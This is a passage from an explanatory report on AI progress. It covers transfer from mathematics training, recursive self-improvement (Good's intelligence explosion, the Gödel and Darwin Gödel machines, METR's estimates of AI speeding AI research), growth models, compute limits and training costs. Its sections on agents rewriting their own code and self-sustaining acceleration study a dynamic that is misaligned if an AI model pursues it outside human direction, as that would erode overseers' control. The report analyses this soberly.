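Finally, a purely mathematical model that cost as much to develop as a general one would have far fewer potential customers. Companies also keep their training data secret, so even the general models in this comparison are poorly documented.

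Smaller experiments give partial answers. DeepSeek took a model trained mainly on code and trained it further, mostly on mathematical text. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to medicine, rose from 49.1% to 54.9%, while its coding scores fell somewhat. The training on mathematics may have helped with the other subjects, but further training of any kind might have raised the exam score.

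Maggie Huan and colleagues tested the question more directly in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They examined more than 20 models trained to reason, and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. They then trained a general model with 14 billion parameters further on mathematics in two ways. It often got worse at other tasks when it learned by imitating worked solutions, but improved in other fields too when it learned by trying problems and receiving a reward for correct answers. The training method may therefore matter as much as the amount of mathematics a model learns. Leading companies now rely heavily on reward-based training, which makes some transfer from mathematics more likely in their models.

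Transfer also works in the other direction. In *Logic-RL* (2025), Tian Xie and colleagues trained a small model on 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model then did better on two American mathematics competitions, even though the puzzles contained no mathematics beyond logic.

Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues compared six fields in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), using 92,000 problems with checkable answers. Training on other fields readily improved the model's performance in mathematics, code and science. For logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, the model needed training on those tasks to improve much. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's original training, which included plenty of mathematics, code and science but little of the other three.

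All these experiments used small models that had already learned from a wide range of text, so they show what extra training does to a general model, not what a purely mathematical model could do. They also used exam-style questions, so they cannot show whether breadth matters more or less for problems that experts have failed to solve for decades. For now, the results favour some breadth, because mathematics was among the fields that gained most easily from practice in others. But the helpful subjects were logic, code and science, and a developer could train a system on all of them without teaching it about weddings, law or product design.

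## Does AI have to improve itself to solve hard problems?

Whether AI has to improve itself to solve hard problems depends on what counts as self-improvement. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported that the models behind the 2026 proofs redesigned themselves. But leading companies train their models partly on the models' own answers, and older AI systems write much of the code that goes into new ones.

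### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that outdoes every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design an even better one, and so on. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

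Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that an explosion need not follow, because new ideas may become harder to find or the process may run short of something other than intelligence. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 50% more capable, that successor designs one that is 25% more capable, and the percentage gain keeps halving. Every machine is better than the one before, but none is ever more than about 2.4 times as capable as the first.

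Good's argument also starts from a superintelligence, a machine that already beats everyone at everything. It is about what would happen after people had built one, and gives no reason to think they would need self-improving AI to build it. Someone who thinks self-improvement is necessary has to start with a less capable AI, one that is good at AI research and improves itself until it can solve problems that no system designed by people could.

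### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a set of axioms describing its hardware, code, surroundings and goal. A second program, the proof searcher, works through possible proofs from these axioms to find one showing that a particular change to the code now would lead to a higher expected score than leaving the code alone and searching further. When it finds one, the machine makes the change. The comparison with further searching prevents the machine from accepting a small improvement when it could expect a much better one by waiting. The machine can change any part of its code,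 including the proof searcher.

Like Hutter's algorithm, the Gödel machine searches through proofs, which takes an enormous amount of time. It also needs axioms from which it can prove that a change to itself would help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this difficulty with an AI agent that writes software. Even a tool for running tests, which would seem an obvious improvement, may confuse the agent if the tool was designed for a different set-up. The result depends on how a language model with billions of weights reacts to the tool, and nobody has axioms from which to prove that. A Gödel machine meant to treat patients would likewise need an exact description of patients.

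Gödel's incompleteness theorem also limits, in principle, a machine that changes itself only when it can prove the change would help. The machine would miss some helpful changes because it could never prove that they help.

### Training on one's own checked answers

The kind of self-improvement that developers use most requires a large collection of problems whose answers a computer can check, and a model that can already solve some of them. The model attempts each problem several times, and a verifier marks the attempts. A training algorithm then changes the model, without requiring a proof for the change, to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The updated model moves on to more problems.

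DeepSeek used a simple version of this method to train its model R1-Zero, which it released in January 2025. Each attempt gets a score relative to the other attempts at the same problem:

score = (*r* − mean of *r*) / standard deviation of *r*

where *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If 12 are right, each right one scores only about +0.6. A rare success on a hard problem therefore changes the model more than a routine success does. During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American competition paper rose from 15.6% to 71%, without any human-written solutions to imitate.

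If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so a developer could not have trained a model to prove the Riemann hypothesis by having it attempt only that problem. The model needs easier problems that it sometimes solves, which is why AlphaProof practised on variants of the problem it was stuck on.

Researchers disagree about how much new ability this training creates. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem and found that those without the training eventually solved at least as many problems as those with it. This suggests the training mainly helped models find answers they could already reach, but in fewer attempts. NVIDIA researchers replied in *ProRL* (2025) that much longer training did produce solutions the original model never found. Both studies used small models.

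Even if Yue and colleagues are right, reliability matters a great deal in a long proof. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, has a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the chance is 37%.

As with self-play in AlphaZero, this training improves the model but doesn't change the learning algorithm, the verifier or, usually, how problems are chosen. People set those, so the training is not recursive self-improvement.

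### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions. The first version could only run commands and view or edit whole files.

In each round, the system picks a "parent" from the archive, favouring versions that score well and have produced few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy then attempts ten tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. One ancestor of the best final agent scored lower than its own parent.

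Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and began to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether self-improvement was responsible for the agents' progress. In one comparison, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never worked on their successors. Progress soon tapered off. This is evidence of a recursive effect, in which the improved agents were better at making further improvements.

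The effect had clear limits. Neither the language model inside the agent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run) nor the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive changed. The initial agent was deliberately basic, so much of the gain came from catching up with existing human designs. After a run of about two weeks, the final agent roughly matched the best open-source agent on SWE-bench but was worse than the best commercial ones. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent's score rose to 59.5%, while the original agent scored only 19% with the same model.

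A version that scores well also does not necessarily produce good new versions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore rates a version by how well the versions descended from it perform.

Among the systems published in 2026, Hyperagents comes closest to Good's loop, because it can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that this approach brought gains in several domains. But rewriting the code around a language model is a small part of AI development. Most of the work goes into training the model, which people and AI systems still do together.

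### OpenAI's pretraining figures

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies track how well their models predict text after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. His post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), included OpenAI's own record, which may show how fast this joint work is going.

The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words and notes the probability *p* that it assigns to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a test text, one calculates

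loss = average of −log *p*

so a perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI used some of its own code as the test text. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

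To look for a change in pace, METR plotted the scores against the models' dates and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026 (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is about seven times as fast. METR left out an unreleased model that OpenAI had included in its own plot.

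The second line covers less than a year and is based on few models. OpenAI admits that the test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which makes scores from before and after harder to compare, but that change came in 2024, so it cannot explain a break in 2026.

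Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which includes training on checked answers.

The break in pace does not appear in two indices that combine many benchmarks. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggested on December 5 that models may differ in how well they use additional output. If so, a model could predict text much better without making equally good use of a long chain of reasoning. METR calls this only a hypothesis.

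If the acceleration is real, AI need not have caused it. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use chips that had become available since. This explains the timing at least as well as help from AI does. If gw is right, the pace should drop again when OpenAI has caught up. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, but OpenAI's data cannot confirm this forecast.

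### Measuring the speed-up at Anthropic

METR has also tried to measure AI's contribution from inside a company. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR interview staff and see internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR compared how fast the models' capabilities had risen in different periods.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that capabilities were rising about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The unreleased models matter because, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

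Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A comment on the study in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's models had no such jump until late 2025, so Anthropic may have been late in getting the same one-off benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models arrived. Both explanations could be partly true, and the evidence that would distinguish them is probably in the material Anthropic removed.

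Data on individual engineers are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that the gain for researchers is still plausibly more than twofold. He reasons that if coding had taken half of their time and the other half were a strict bottleneck, their code output could at most have doubled, which is well short of the reported eightfold increase. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his analysis, and engineers may be writing code that they would not previously have thought worth writing.

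People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the result is still a reason to be careful with surveys that rely on such estimates.

Progress is slower in the parts of research that call for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on tasks relevant to AI research. One task was to design new evaluations for METR. Its staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

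### When does progress feed on itself?

A doubling of speed is not yet a runaway process. As Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, points out, more productive research can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Economists study the difference with a model that Charles Jones developed for innovation in general. Let *A* be the level of software, measured by how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computation, and let *E* be the research effort. Then

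growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^*a* × *A*^(−*b*)

The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

If people do all the research and their number stays the same, *E* is constant and growth slows with every improvement. Now suppose AI supplies the effort. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and

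growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(*a* − *b*)

The growth rate rises with *A* only if *a* is greater than *b*. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, an increase of about 7%. If *a* is 0.35 instead, each doubling multiplies it by 2^(−0.15), a fall of about 10%.

| | Constant human effort, *b* = 0.5 | AI effort, *a* = 0.35, *b* = 0.5 | AI effort, *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.5 |
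|---|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate with each doubling | −29% | −10% | +7% |
| Growth rate after ten doublings, compared with the start | 3% | 35% | 200% |
| Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year | 75 years | 17 years | 7.5 years |

In the last column, the doublings come faster and faster, and the formula predicts infinitely many of them within about 15 years. No real process can do that, so *a* or *b* would have to change before then. Cunningham and colleagues likewise note that in their own models, a self-sustaining acceleration can begin and then run out.

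Estimates of the two exponents leave the question open. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put the ratio of *a* to *b* for AI software at about 1.2, just enough for acceleration, but considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated the actual figure at 9%, based on how much engineers report that AI helps them. They also found signs that the figure was rising, and did not rule out that it would reach 15% soon.

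They add that AI might become much better at AI research without improving equally at everything else. Rapid self-improvement inside AI companies would then help mathematics or medicine less than one might expect from its speed.

### The compute bottleneck

In the simple model, research depends only on effort, but AI researchers also need chips for experiments. They usually have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

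How much a shortage of chips would limit research depends on how easily researchers' effort can replace chips, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 0.5 and chips and researchers start with equal weight, even an infinite number of researchers could only double research output. With the same weights and an elasticity of 1, a thousand times as many researchers would produce about 32 times as much. Above 1, enough researchers could make up for any shortage of chips.

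Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first version gave 2.58, which means there is no bottleneck. The second accounted for the growing size of leading models, which means a fixed stock of chips can run fewer full-scale experiments over time. It gave about zero, which means extra researchers would achieve almost nothing. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to choose between the two estimates.

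Defenders of a software-driven acceleration reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments, because they choose more promising ideas, catch mistakes before a run begins and stop failing runs early. Researchers can also test many ideas on small models. And more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, because an experiment that needed a thousand chips may later need a hundred.

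The reply about small models is weaker for improvements that only show their value at large scale, and stronger for improvements in data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in small-scale tests. It found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. AI systems can sort and rewrite text in bulk, but checking that the new data is better still takes a training run.

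Anthropic's experience gives some support to each side. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than additional computing power to recent gains in capability. But Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version. Companies can also buy more chips, as far as money and electricity allow, so a bottleneck could slow the loop without stopping it.

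### Did the models behind the proofs improve themselves?

According to the published accounts, the models that proved the major theorems of 2026 recorded what they learned as text while they worked, much as a mathematician uses a notebook. OpenAI's agents sent each other millions of messages about Navier–Stokes, and Alpöge and Claude built on weeks of earlier attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic have not mentioned any change to the models' weights during the work, but they have disclosed too little to rule it out.

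A system can change its weights while it works on a problem. AlphaProof did this when it trained on variants of the hardest olympiad problems, but people designed the training procedure, and AlphaProof could not alter it.

AI helped to build the 2026 models, and METR's estimates for Anthropic give a rough idea of how much. If capabilities rose twice as fast as before in the year to October 2026, that year brought two years of progress at the old rate. If AI was responsible for between half and all of the extra speed, the same progress would have taken 16 to 24 months without it, and the model that worked with Alpöge would have arrived four months to a year later. The delay would have been even shorter if nostalgebraist is right about reinforcement learning. No comparable estimate exists for OpenAI's models. The only precise figure from another company is the 1% that AlphaEvolve cut from Gemini's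 training time.

Without help from AI, then, people would probably still have had the Riemann proof, but in 2027 instead of 2026, unless building the model required a step that human engineers couldn't do, and nobody has named one.

Self-improvement cannot be logically necessary for any problem that a computer can solve. An AI system consists of weights and code, and an exact copy would solve the same problems however it was made. In practice, nobody could write out billions of weights by hand, and training on checked answers is almost a requirement for the general models that now lead in mathematics. But EQP and the SAT solvers solved hard open problems without learning from examples.

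The evidence so far counts against the claim that people must wait for *recursive* self-improvement. Before November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis would have been a natural example of a problem that only a recursively self-improving AI could solve. The proofs do not refute the claim for problems that remain open, because human-led progress in AI might become too slow before AI is good enough to solve them.

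In the growth model, if an unsolved problem needed software ten doublings better than today's, a constant number of human researchers would take 75 years to write it, on the assumptions in the table. AI researchers would cut this to 17 years, even in the case where progress keeps slowing down. Someone who wants the answer within their lifetime could therefore need AI that helps to build AI. Only the further cut to 7.5 years depends on self-sustaining acceleration.

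## What do computing power, money and energy permit?

By 2030, companies could probably train general models with over a thousand times as much computation as most of the Claude models released in 2026. Money may run short before electricity or chips do, because AI companies cannot keep quadrupling their spending every year for much longer. But a system only has to be good enough to solve the problem at hand, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling fast.

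### What more training compute buys

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues described how a language model's loss depends on its training compute:

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

where *L* is the loss (lower is better), *C* is the training compute and *C*₀ is a constant. Because the exponent is so small, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%. Lowering it by 10% takes about 8 times as much compute, and halving it takes about a million times as much.

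Suppose a model starts with a loss of 3 and its developers want to lower that by 0.3, three times over.

| Loss | Typical probability given to the correct next token | Training compute, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 5% | 1 |
| 2.7 | 7% | 8 times |
| 2.4 | 9% | 87 times |
| 2.1 | 12% | 1,250 times |

The first step multiplies the compute by 8, the second by 10.5 and the third by 14. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the law by adding a floor to the prediction error, because no amount of compute makes every word of a text predictable. Near the floor, each step takes even more compute.

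Loss is not the same as ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and fitted

capability = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *F* is the training compute, *b* rises as training methods improve, and *k* is about 0.168. Ten times as much compute therefore adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so closing that gap with compute alone would have taken about 500 times as much of it. This figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, which gave values from 0.12 to 0.20. With those values, the answer could be anything from 190 to 6,300 times.

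### What more inference compute buys

Developers can also spend more computation on running a model. If it has a probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of success and 460 give 99%.

Progress on a whole set of problems is slower, because the model soon solves the easy ones and has a much smaller chance on those that remain. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues had a DeepSeek coding model try to fix real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. They found that curves of this kind often follow the formula

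share solved = exp(−*a* × *n*^(−*b*))

The curve through those two points has *a* = 1.84 and *b* = 0.21. The model would then solve about 32% of the problems with 10 attempts, 50% with 100 and 65% with 1,000. As with training, each further gain takes a larger multiple of the computation. AlphaProof needed a thousand times as much computation per problem to go from solving 44% of past olympiad problems to solving 58%, although it used the extra computation for training as well as search.

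These gains also depend on a verifier. Brown and colleagues could run tests to see whether a bug was fixed. When they had no such check and had to choose an answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the results stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

### Four limits on growth

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether the compute used for the largest training runs could keep quadrupling every year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations (single steps of arithmetic), 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by then. It estimated separately how large a run each of four limits would allow.

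| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power, using several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Network and processing delays | Not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on larger training runs. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a general model from 2024, on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would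 reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts. The United States generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023, so it has enough electricity, but delivering 6 gigawatts to one site is difficult, which is why there is interest in spreading a training run over several data centres.

The data limit follows from Hoffmann and colleagues' proposed rule of training on about 20 tokens per model weight. By this rule, a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need about 800 trillion tokens. Longterm Wiki puts the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens. A model can learn from the same text up to four times with little loss, so this would be just enough, and images, video and machine-generated text would add more.

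Delays matter because the model has to finish learning from one batch of text before it starts on the next, and each batch must pass through the model's layers in order. Developers can use larger batches, but beyond a certain size these bring little benefit. *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) estimated that moving data between chips would limit training beyond 2 × 10^28 operations, a tenth of the run that Epoch AI had earlier thought feasible, unless developers found ways to use much larger batches.

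### How the projections look in 2026

Later estimates of the power needed have stayed close to Epoch AI's 6 gigawatts. In a joint white paper, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute expect the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports another Epoch AI projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial site uses.

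Countries differ in which limit they reach first. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

Actual training runs seem to have grown more slowly than Epoch AI's study allowed. If training runs quadruple in size every year and reach 2 × 10^29 operations at the end of 2030, a run at the end of 2026 would use about 8 × 10^26. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used less than 10^26. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this total includes reinforcement learning.

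The figure surprised people who follow the subject. One commenter on that post had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Claude Opus 4 models, which would be at least three times too high if they were among the "most". The commenter also pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26. Other companies' training runs may have exceeded that too. Epoch AI estimated that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10^26, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

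A company can therefore build a leading model without coming near the physical limits. This doesn't refute the 2024 study, which was about what would be possible rather than what companies would choose to do.

Spending has risen as fast as the study's trend. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling each year, it would reach $1 trillion a year around the end of 2028. Epoch AI notes that global capital spending on AI is only now approaching that level.

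So far, the leading companies have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Once they have most of the chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as total production. Epoch AI points out that production takes longer to expand as projects get bigger, since a company that once rented a few chips now has to wait for new data centres and chip factories. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Otherwise, repeating this decade's growth in training compute would take until about 2050.

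### Getting more from the same compute

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. To measure this, Ho and colleagues subtracted the part of each model's capability attributable to its training compute. The remainder rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, which means the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year (exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6). Matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 3 × 10^24 operations two years later.

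The uncertainty in *k* matters here too, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year. On the central estimates, quadrupling compute each year adds about 0.23 a year to capability, and better methods add about 0.3. Together they account for nearly all of the 0.55 a year by which leading models were improving. By these estimates, if training compute stopped growing, progress would continue at a little over half its former speed.

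That is probably too optimistic, because researchers need computing power to find more efficient methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this dependence in its model, where a slowdown in compute also slows the improvement in algorithms.

Some of the recent gains came after pretraining. In an example Radar Digital takes from Kaplan's post, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. By contrast, OpenAI made GPT-4.5 much larger than its predecessors. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the model's disappointing reception in early 2025 led many people to conclude that scaling had stopped working. But OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026, starting with GPT-5.3, as Don't Worry About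 the Vase points out.

Reinforcement learning may not bring equally large gains in every field. Epoch AI measured the speed-up in reasoning models mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A sixfold annual gain in efficiency is therefore a better guide to the future cost of proofs than to that of services such as legal advice.

### What narrow and general systems cost to train

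Companies seldom publish what a model cost, but some have published how much computing they used, which gives a rough price.

| System | Type | Published computation | Approximate cost of that computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Narrow | 128 TPU cores for 11 days | $34,000, at $1 per core-hour |
| AlphaProof | Narrow | 180,000 TPU-days | $4 million to $9 million, at $1 to $2 per TPU-hour |
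| Llama 3.1 405B | General | 16,000 H100s for 72 days | $55 million, at $2 per chip-hour |
| A model trained with 10^26 operations | General | 2.5 times Llama's total | $140 million, at the same price |

Training Llama 3.1 cost about 1,600 times as much as training AlphaFold 2, but only 6 to 13 times as much as training AlphaProof. More than half of AlphaProof's computation went into producing its practice problems.

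AlphaFold was cheap because other people had already paid for its data. If each of the 170,000 known protein structures cost $100,000 to measure, the collection cost $17 billion, about half a million times as much as the final training run. In a field without such a collection, a narrow system could easily cost more than a general model.

The table also leaves out salaries, failed experiments and earlier versions, which can cost far more than the final run. At these prices, a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter of 2026. Much of the rest goes to research and running models for customers. Longterm Wiki cites a projection that training the largest general models will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

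### When does a general model pay for itself?

Suppose a general model costs *G* to build and *g* to run on each problem. The alternative is to build a specialised system for each problem, which costs *S*, and then run it, which costs *s*. For *n* problems, the general model costs *G* + *ng* in total and the specialised systems cost *n*(*S* + *s*). The two are equal when

*n* = *G* / (*S* + *s* − *g*)

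and for any larger number of problems, the general model is cheaper.

If a general model costs $1 billion and a specialised system for each problem costs $5 million, roughly what AlphaProof's computing cost, the general model breaks even after about 200 problems. Adding running costs of $100,000 per problem for the general model and $10,000 for a specialised one raises that number only to 204.

A general model pays off after 200 fields that would each otherwise need a separate system, rather than after 200 problems, because one specialised system can solve many problems. AlphaFold, for example, has predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins. If each specialised system can handle ten problems, the general model needs about 2,000 problems to pay off. The October release from OpenAI contained about 234 full solutions, which alone would have justified a billion-dollar model if every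 problem needed its own specialised system. But one good theorem prover might have solved many of them.

Other changes to the comparison favour general models. These models earn money from other work, so research does not have to cover their whole cost. Some attempts to build specialised systems fail, and the returns from the successful ones have to cover those losses.

| Assumption | Problems needed for the general model to pay off |
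|---|---|
| $1 billion against $5 million per problem | 200 |
| Each specialised system solves ten problems | 2,000 |
| A specialised system costs only $50,000 | 20,000 |
| One in five specialised projects succeeds | 40 |
| Research has to cover only 1% of the general model's cost | 2 |

If running the general model on each problem costs more than building and running a specialised system for it, the general model is more expensive however many problems there are. The tokens OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes would have cost about $6.5 million at public prices. A specialised system that could solve the problem for $5 million would have been cheaper, but nobody knew how to build one.

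That condition is the formula's biggest weakness, because the formula assumes both kinds of system are certain to succeed and compares only their prices. It also leaves out time, although experts may need years to design a specialised system, while an existing general model can start on a new problem the same day. And it leaves out harm from either kind of system, so it can show which is cheaper for the buyer but not which is better for society.

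### Do the limits make narrow AI the only affordable route?

One argument for narrow AI is that general models will soon need more money and electricity than anyone can supply, so specialised systems will be the only affordable way to solve the remaining problems.

The argument is mistaken because the cost of building the next general model is separate from the cost of using one that already exists. Once *G* is spent, another problem costs only *g*, which for OpenAI's October release was very roughly $17,000 per full solution at most. A mathematician choosing between that model and a $5 million specialised prover would choose the general model, even if nobody ever trained a larger one.

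Training a model to a given capability also becomes cheaper over time. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, training that costs $1 billion today would cost about $28 million in two years. If it only halves each year, which is near the low end of Ho and colleagues' range, the same training would cost $250 million. Limits on growth restrict how good the best model can be, but they do not stop existing capabilities from becoming cheaper.

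Narrow AI systems also need chips and power, though usually much less than general ones, and they often run short of data sooner. Doubling AlphaFold's collection of measured protein structures would mean paying for another 170,000 measurements or waiting for other laboratories to make them. What a general model has learned from other fields may help it get around such gaps.

Narrow systems are clearly cheaper when a suitable method and any data it needs already exist. Replacing GraphCast or a SAT solver with a general model would not save money. But a general model can help write the narrow program, as in AlphaEvolve, and users can then run that program cheaply without the model.

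### Could the limits put the hardest problems out of reach?

The opposing argument is that general models will stop improving before they can solve the hardest problems, because training compute cannot grow for much longer.

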